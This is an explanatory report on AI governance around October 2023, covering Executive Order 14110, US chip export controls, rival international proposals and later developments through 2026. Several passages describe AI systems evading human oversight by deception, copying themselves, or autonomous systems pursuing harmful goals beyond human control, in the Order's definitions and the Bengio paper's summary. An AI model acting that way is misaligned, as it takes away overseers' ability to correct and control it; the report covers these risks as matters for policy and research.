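# AI governance in October 2023: Executive Order 14110 and the rival proposals for global rules

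## What happened in October 2023, and why did so many governments act at once?

AI governance covers the laws, regulations, agreements and voluntary standards that governments and other institutions use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the last two weeks of October 2023, governments and international bodies announced an unusual number of these measures. The United States issued new export rules and then Executive Order 14110 ("the Order"), President Joe Biden's wide-ranging directive on AI. China, the United Nations, Britain and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, each issued their own proposal.

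- 17 October: the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.
- 18 October: President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing.
- 26 October: UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a 39-member advisory body on AI.
- 26 October: British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Royal Society in London.
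- 30 October: Biden signed the Order at the White House.
- 30 October: the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- 1 and 2 November: Britain was due to host an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### Why the dates fell so close together

Many governments acted at the same time partly because politicians, like everyone else, had just seen for themselves what the technology could do. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, his remarks at the launch of the advisory body, Guterres pointed to the past year's advance in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. He said he had watched a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. Four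 days later, in the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he had seen a fake of himself and wondered when he had said those things.

Warnings from AI developers added to the pressure on governments. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of the three main AI companies, according to *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk. The statement gave heads of government a respectable source to cite. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read it out, said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet, and argued that leaders had a duty to act when the developers themselves were warning of it.

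None of this explains why so much happened within a fortnight. The summit is the best explanation for the last week of the month. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported on 25 October that the White House had timed the Order for just before Vice President Kamala Harris's expected trip to Britain. The G7 leaders closed their statement by looking forward to the summit. *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*, by the law firm Linklaters, treated the Order as the most striking example of the momentum the summit had created.

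That reading probably overstates the summit's influence. The G7 had begun the work that led to its code in May, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted, and the White House was already hurrying its order along in August. The summit seems to have determined the publication dates more than the contents. It also had little to do with the first two entries in the calendar. The chip rules updated controls that were just a year old, and Xi spoke at a forum whose date had long been settled. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) place his announcement on the morning of 18 October, less than a day after the chip rules came out. That is too soon for the initiative to have been a response to them, though it may well have been a response to the previous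 year's controls.

The state of Congress helps explain why the American measures came from the executive branch. Axios described Congress as struggling to fund the government and choose a Speaker of the House. Biden still asked Congress for legislation when he signed the Order.

### What was already in place

The October measures built on earlier export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The think tank CSIS, in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), described the aim as curbing Chinese military AI. The rules required licences for certain chips with very fast data links, for items bound for supercomputers, and for equipment going to Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 to 14 nanometres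 or below.

Inside the United States, the approach was gentler and relied on voluntary measures. NIST, the federal standards agency, had written an AI Risk Management Framework at the direction of Congress, after 18 months of work with companies and public bodies. It gives organisations a voluntary method for finding and managing the risks of their AI systems. IAPP's *NIST launches AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) dates the release to 26 January 2023. In July, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists commitments that include testing security before release, sharing information about risks, and investing in cybersecurity. Of these American measures, only the chip controls were binding on companies,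 and they restricted exports, not what American developers did with their own models.

China had moved faster at home. Its interim measures on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, took effect on 15 August 2023 and placed binding duties on companies offering such services to the Chinese public. The BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* described China's rules as strict and already in force, and contrasted them with the European Union's AI Act, which was still going through the legislative process. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, but negotiators did not reach a political agreement until December 2023.

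### Models, weights and computing power

Most of the October texts concern foundation models. Developers train a foundation model, such as GPT-4, on broad data, and people can then apply it to many different tasks. This generality makes such models awkward to regulate. A regulator can judge a system for reading X-rays against the needs of a hospital, but a single foundation model might draft letters, write software or help somebody plan an attack.

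Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until its outputs improve. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Order's official text in the Federal Register (2023), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault or cut off an abusive customer, but once it has published them, it cannot recall the copies.

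Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. A red team might spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, so that the developer learns of the weakness before anyone else does. Red-teaming can show that a danger exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a danger is absent, because the testers may have missed the prompt that works.

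The remaining concept is a pair of quantities that people often confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, much as a journey has a total distance. Computing capacity is the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips can perform each second, which is more like a speed. The Order has a threshold of each kind: 10^26 operations for a model, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Dividing the total by the rate gives the time that a cluster exactly at its threshold would need to train a model exactly at the other:

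10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That figure assumes that the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed throughout, which does not happen in real training runs. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same job takes about 29 days. A cluster one-tenth as fast would need about 116 days at full speed, so its owner could train a model that reaches the first threshold on a cluster far below the second. The export rules of 17 October, by contrast, restrict chips by how many operations each can perform per second, regardless of what the buyer plans to train.

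### What legal force each measure had

The announcements of that fortnight looked alike in the news, but they differed greatly in whom they could compel.

An executive order is an instruction from the president that binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress. It does not create new powers over private companies, so a president who wants to impose duties on them has to use a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report to the government. He described it as a law for the most urgent moments, such as wartime mobilisation or the making of COVID vaccines. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on cloud companies with foreign customers.

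The weakness of an executive order is that the next president can revoke it with a signature. President Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under the Order. Trump therefore directed his advisers, in a further order published in the Federal Register (2025), to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken because of it.

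Export regulations have more legal force. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip rules under standing authority from Congress, granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence breaks the law. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) shows how quickly it could act. It issued the two main rules as "interim final" rules, which an agency can adopt before taking comments. The chip rule was to take effect on 16 November, while the public had 60 days to comment. The bureau also added two Chinese companies and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology, and this took effect the same day. A new administration can rewrite such rules too, but the statute stays in place.

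The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes itself as "voluntary guidance", meant to serve while governments work out fuller rules. In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders only "call on" developers to commit to it (G7, 2023). Ignoring the code breaks no law and carries no penalty, but the code can still matter because it gives customers, journalists and later lawmakers a standard to hold companies to.

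The UN group could only advise. Its members served in a personal capacity, so nothing they agreed committed the governments or companies that employed them. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023) set the first meeting for 27 October, with preliminary recommendations due by the end of the year and final ones by the summer of 2024. Guterres wanted the results to feed into negotiations among member states, which alone could make them binding.

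China's text is another familiar type of document, the diplomatic initiative, in which one government publishes its positions and invites others to support them. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of suggestions and appeals, most of them beginning "we should", and has no signature page or enforcement clause. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to Guterres in a document catalogued as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Governments often use such letters to present a national position to other UN members without asking them to vote on it.

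Sunak's announcements had no legal force. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the institute he promised would test models that companies voluntarily gave it access to. Only the two American instruments, the executive order and the export rules, could compel anyone. The export rules applied directly to companies, while the order required agencies to carry out the president's instructions first.

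### The argument among researchers

While governments were settling their texts, AI researchers published two documents urging them in different directions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research group at Berkeley, dates the first to 24 October. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments were badly behind. Its 24 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern deep learning, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and several scholars at Chinese universities, among them the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

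*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* argued that AI systems might outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next. Technology companies had the cash to enlarge their biggest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and AI was already helping to write the software behind further AI. The paper also warned about autonomous systems, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Such a system might end up with a harmful goal because a malicious person gave it one, or because nobody yet knows how to instil complex values reliably. If it were also skilled at hacking and persuasion, people might not be able to stop it. The paper added that people might also lose control gradually, with companies and armies handing over more and more decisions because rivals who kept humans checking everything would be slower and more expensive.

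Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to register models, monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and examine the strongest systems before release. For exceptionally capable future models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, pause it, and require security strong enough to keep out a hostile state's hackers. Much of this depends on forecasts, and the group conceded that current systems lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. The October measures did not satisfy them. When they revised the paper in 2024, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they acknowledged "promising first steps" but judged that existing initiatives still barely addressed autonomous systems.

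The other document, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, appeared at the end of the month, the day before the summit, and gathered 1,821 signatures. Yann LeCun of Meta signed it, although he had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Other signatories included Andrew Ng, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, security expert Bruce Schneier, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories accepted that people can misuse openly available models, but replied that people can misuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies, and called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

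The two positions overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy, and they too worried about a few powerful actors controlling AI. The signatories of the openness statement acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. Some of them also had a commercial stake, since Meta and the French company Mistral AI published the weights of their models.

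The remaining disagreement is over the most capable models. Outside scrutiny is a strong argument for publishing weights if the worst likely outcome is a fault that somebody can find and fix, but a weak one if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, because one malicious user may do the damage before others have finished examining the model. Neither document contained a test of which case applied to the models of 2023. The statement gave no examples to support its claim that openness had repeatedly made technology safer, and the paper's gravest scenarios concerned systems that did not yet exist.

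## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what became of it?

In October 2023 nobody outside the AI companies could say how dangerous the next generation of models would be, and the Order mainly required those companies to provide information. Biden told the Commerce Department to make the largest developers report their training plans, security and test results. He did not require them to obtain a licence, pass a test or delay a release. Most of the Order's 36 pages in the Federal Register instruct federal agencies to carry out tasks by set deadlines. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, therefore classifies it as a document that applies mainly to government.

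### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. They fell on any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, the Order's term for a large general-purpose model with dangerous abilities, or that showed an intention to develop one. Such a company had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about:

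- its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security guarded them
- the results of its red-teaming, and what it had done to make the model safer

The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: that a model would help non-state groups make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy and spread itself. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. A bad result had no automatic consequence, because section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a release.

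The order separately required anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Officials would then know who could train a very large model, even if nobody had announced one.

Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, which is best known for letting the government have its orders filled before a factory's other orders. Section 705 of the Act also lets the president demand information from businesses, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries that supply the military. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

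Biden also wanted to know when foreigners rented American computers to train powerful models. He invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The emergency in this case dated from 2015 and concerned malicious cyber activity. Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report these training runs and identify the customers. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. Within 180 days, Commerce also had to propose that resellers verify their foreign customers and record their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. These requirements would bind cloud providers only once Commerce issued final rules.

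### Which models and clusters counted

The Federal Register text defines a dual-use foundation model by how a developer makes it and by what it can do. Its developer trains it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learns from the data itself without people labelling each example. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

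- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last example is striking in a government document of 2023 because it treats loss of control as a matter for national security officials, alongside weapons and hacking. A model with dangerous abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

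A company cannot know before training whether its model will meet a definition like this. The Order therefore set interim thresholds that a company could check in advance, and required the Commerce Department to replace them and keep the replacements up to date. The interim thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. They also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

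A cluster at the Order's threshold, running at a realistic 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, counting operations on 16-bit numbers. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough by that count. The Order did not specify which count to use.

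The biological threshold was far easier to reach. A cluster of only 100 H100s, a thousandth of the size, would pass 10^23 operations in the same 29 days, so a start-up or a well-funded university could reach it. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model it had trained with about 10^24 operations.

The thresholds also left gaps. The cluster threshold covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites, though it would still have to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The interim test for foreign cloud customers was looser, because it required both a model above 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could avoid a report by training the same model more slowly on a smaller cluster.

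### What the Order told agencies to do

The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and red-teaming. It gave the Energy Department the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, had to assess the risks AI might pose to it. The White House was then to coordinate steps towards making safety guidelines compulsory for that infrastructure, which could eventually have placed duties on many more companies than section 4.2 did.

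To address biological risk, Biden ordered a study by the National Academies and a screening framework for companies that make synthetic DNA to order. Screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer, to prevent people from buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen. The framework only encouraged suppliers to screen orders, but agencies that fund the life sciences were to require grant holders to buy from suppliers that followed it.

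The order's labelling provisions were milder than much of the news coverage suggested, and they did not require private companies to label anything. The Commerce Department was to report on watermarking, which embeds a hard-to-remove signal in AI output, and on ways to trace where content came from. The budget office would then issue guidance on labelling the government's own material. Biden postponed a decision on open weights, asking Commerce to consult the public on their risks and benefits and to report within 270 days.

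Other sections, which make up much of the Order, required officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, protect workers from undue surveillance, enforce civil rights law where algorithms affect hiring or housing, and manage the government's own use of AI. Opponents objected to the civil rights provisions as well as to the reporting duties.

### The case against the Order, and the replies

Critics said that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to keep factories supplying the armed forces. A report on how a chatbot behaves in testing seems far removed from that purpose. Defenders could point to section 705, under which Commerce had surveyed industries for decades. That argument is fairly strong for a survey but weaker for a permanent reporting system, which looks much more like regulation. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked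 the Order.

A more technical objection was that the threshold measured the compute used in training, which does not directly measure danger. Better methods produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, as the Order implicitly acknowledged by setting a lower threshold for biological models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that warrant notification and closer testing, then use the test results to decide what precautions to require. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. By that standard the Order used compute sensibly, since crossing the threshold triggered only a reporting requirement.

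Critics also complained that the Order would slow American companies down, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it on these grounds. But the burden in 2023 was small. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, and the few companies likely to exceed it could easily handle the paperwork. The complaint had more merit for small biology companies, and for anyone who expected reporting to lead to licensing.

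Congress had never voted on the Order's requirements. Supporters could answer that both of the emergency powers Biden used came from statutes and that Congress had offered nothing better. That is a reasonable defence of the Order's legality, but the next president could still revoke the Order.

### What agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies completed much of the work that needed no new regulation. Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to lead testing, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. The White House issued the DNA screening framework in April 2024, and NIST published its guidance on generative AI in July. After its consultation, Commerce recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The budget office told agencies to appoint chief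 AI officers and to apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety.

The duties on companies, the most discussed part of the Order, made less progress and never became standing regulations. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful systems. Commerce published its proposed rule for cloud providers the same day. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system, under which companies would report every quarter if they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. It took comments until 11 October. Neither rule was final when Biden left office.

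Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and describes existing policies as barriers to innovation. It directed three presidential advisers to find any action under the revoked Order that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any such action. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on federal use of AI.

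### What survived

Trump's officials kept more than this language suggests. The budget office replaced its memoranda in April 2025 but retained the chief AI officers and special safeguards for high-impact uses. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted that in June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre dropped "safety" from its name but continued to test models.

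California later wrote the 10^26 figure into state law. Its legislature first passed a bill using the figure, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a fierce argument, much of it over liability. State legislators then concentrated on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It found that bills in California, New York and Michigan would all require large developers to publish their safety and security protocols. Newsom signed California's, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

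New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. The states went further than Biden in one respect, since developers reported to the government under the Order, while SB 53 makes much of the information public.

### Does 10^26 still pick out the most capable models?

By late 2026, many of the models the threshold was meant to catch fell below it. In early December, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some that had advanced the state of the art.

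The disclosure refers only to "most" models, so there may be exceptions, and the strongest models are the most likely ones. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute, because developers might soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that the amount of compute needed for the dangerous abilities is what matters. SB 53 would still apply to a company because of its largest model, but it would not require a release report for a smaller model that was nearly as capable.

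More efficient algorithms explain much of the change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale of capability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 5 × 10^23, in October 2026. The rate is uncertain and may differ between tasks, but even a much slower one would leave a fixed threshold badly out of date.

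A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but let through more of the efficient models that McCandlish described.

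In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considered pretraining loss as a possible alternative to compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. It captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan pointed out that it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Compute still has one practical advantage over any test of ability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

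### The federal position in late 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year opposing regulation of frontier AI, including state regulation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) traces the "remarkable shift" in officials' statements to that announcement.

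On 2 June Trump signed a new order, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported as a reversal. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) drops compute altogether. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

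The classified test measures danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but it covers only cyber risk, and outsiders cannot check it. The reporting duties in Biden's order had also covered biological weapons and self-replication, and they applied while a model was still in training.

A second voluntary arrangement followed in September, when six companies signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

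Congress, meanwhile, had begun to write the statute that the Order lacked. A draft Great American AI Act, circulated in June, would have established CAISI in law, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it could override those laws. In July its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this bill would have overridden new state laws only on matters such as auditing and incident reports.

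*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that had been proposed by early December. None would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, a power Biden never claimed.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
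| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised by Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That seems inconsistent with the June order's clause against licensing, unless companies have come to treat a voluntary review as mandatory.

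The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals and is the only one with a Republican backer. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development, which would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the Act's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, longer than the Order lasted.

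## How did the US chip controls work, and what did China propose in reply?

Biden's order covered how American developers trained and tested their models, while the export rule of 17 October determined which foreign companies could buy the chips needed to train such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule partly because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had found a legal way round the 2022 version within weeks.

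### How Nvidia got round the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Patel, Xie and colleagues, *Wafer Wars*, 2023). This exchange rate, called the interconnect speed, matters because the thousands of chips used to train a large model constantly pass results to one another.

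Nvidia therefore only had to cut the interconnect speed of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes per second to sell it in China, where it was called the A800. It then did the same to the newer H100 and called it the H800. Neither chip lost any processing speed. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China, and judged that they performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) similarly found that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

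### The tests that replaced it

The new rule dropped the interconnect limit. It sorted chips by their total processing performance (TPP), their performance density (PD), and whether the manufacturer had designed or marketed them for data centres.

TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Including the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second can usually perform about 200 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 1,600 at both bit lengths. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

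PD is the TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Without a density test, a Chinese buyer could have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones that fell just below the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that only lowering the TPP limit would also have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from older ones.

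These were the thresholds for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | PD | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notification |

The bureau would deny a full licence for China by default. Under the notification procedure, an exporter told the bureau about a planned sale, and officials had 25 days to let it proceed or require a licence. Chips made for other purposes, such as gaming, were not controlled below a TPP of 4,800 and needed only a notification above it.

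By Nvidia's specifications, the H800 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

PD = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Both figures are more than three times the level that triggered a full licence. The density test also covered much weaker chips. Nvidia's L4 has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its die is so small that its PD is about 6.6. Patel and colleagues were surprised to find it restricted, since even people who wanted tough controls had not asked for that.

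They also predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China around these rules. Within weeks, word emerged of the H20, which did exactly that. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of the same size:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

PD = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 fell outside both notification tests. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, just under the first test's threshold of 2,400. Its performance density (PD), which is TPP divided by die area, was under the second test's threshold of 3.2. Nvidia had kept the H100's large die and disabled most of its processing power, but the disabled silicon still counted towards the area. At the H20's TPP, any die larger than 740 square millimetres would have kept PD below 3.2.

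The H20 had 15 per cent of the H800's processing power, so it was a poor chip for training. But the new rule did not limit interconnect or memory speed, so Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips and gave the H20 faster memory than the H800. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed for running a trained model, and Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers for that work.

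### Who else the rule covered

The 2022 controls had applied to China and Macau. The new ones added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The bureau would approve licences by default for most of these countries, so it mainly gained a record of where the chips went. It would deny licences by default for countries under an American arms embargo.

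The rule also required exporters to get a licence to sell a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chip was going. In CSET's example, the bureau would probably approve a sale of H100s bound for Saudi Arabia if the buyer was a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud, but refuse it if the buyer was a subsidiary of Alibaba. CSET notes that the bureau had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent evasion in this way.

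Other provisions aimed to stop Chinese companies from having their own advanced chip designs manufactured abroad. The bureau added Biren and Moore Threads, which were among China's most promising designers of AI chips, to the Entity List. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, now needed a licence to supply them. If another Chinese customer's design had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, the foundry had to treat this as a "red flag" and investigate.

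The foundry rules had a weakness, because a factory cannot easily tell who will end up with a chip. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC had been barred from supplying for four years.

### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could still rent the H100s they were barred from buying. The bureau had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from putting controlled chips in their own foreign data centres, but not from renting time in other companies' data centres, including those of American companies. The cloud provisions of Biden's order would have required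 reports on such customers without barring them.

The bureau recognised the problem and invited suggestions. It also asked whether engineers could build the limit into the hardware. In its example, up to 256 AI chips would work together at full speed but could send data outside the group at no more than one gigabyte per second. The chips would identify one another with cryptographic keys held in tamper-proof circuits. A buyer could then train small models but could not combine many groups to train a very large one. The bureau might exempt products with these limits from the controls.

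### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese companies had plenty of warning and used it to stockpile. Patel and colleagues reported that by October 2023 these companies had bought millions of units of high-bandwidth memory from South Korean manufacturers, although no Chinese factory was yet making enough AI chips to use them. Chip factories also rushed to buy equipment, and Lam Research, an American toolmaker, doubled its revenue from China in a single quarter. Stockpiles delay a control's effect, so the first year or two of evidence probably understates how effective it can be.

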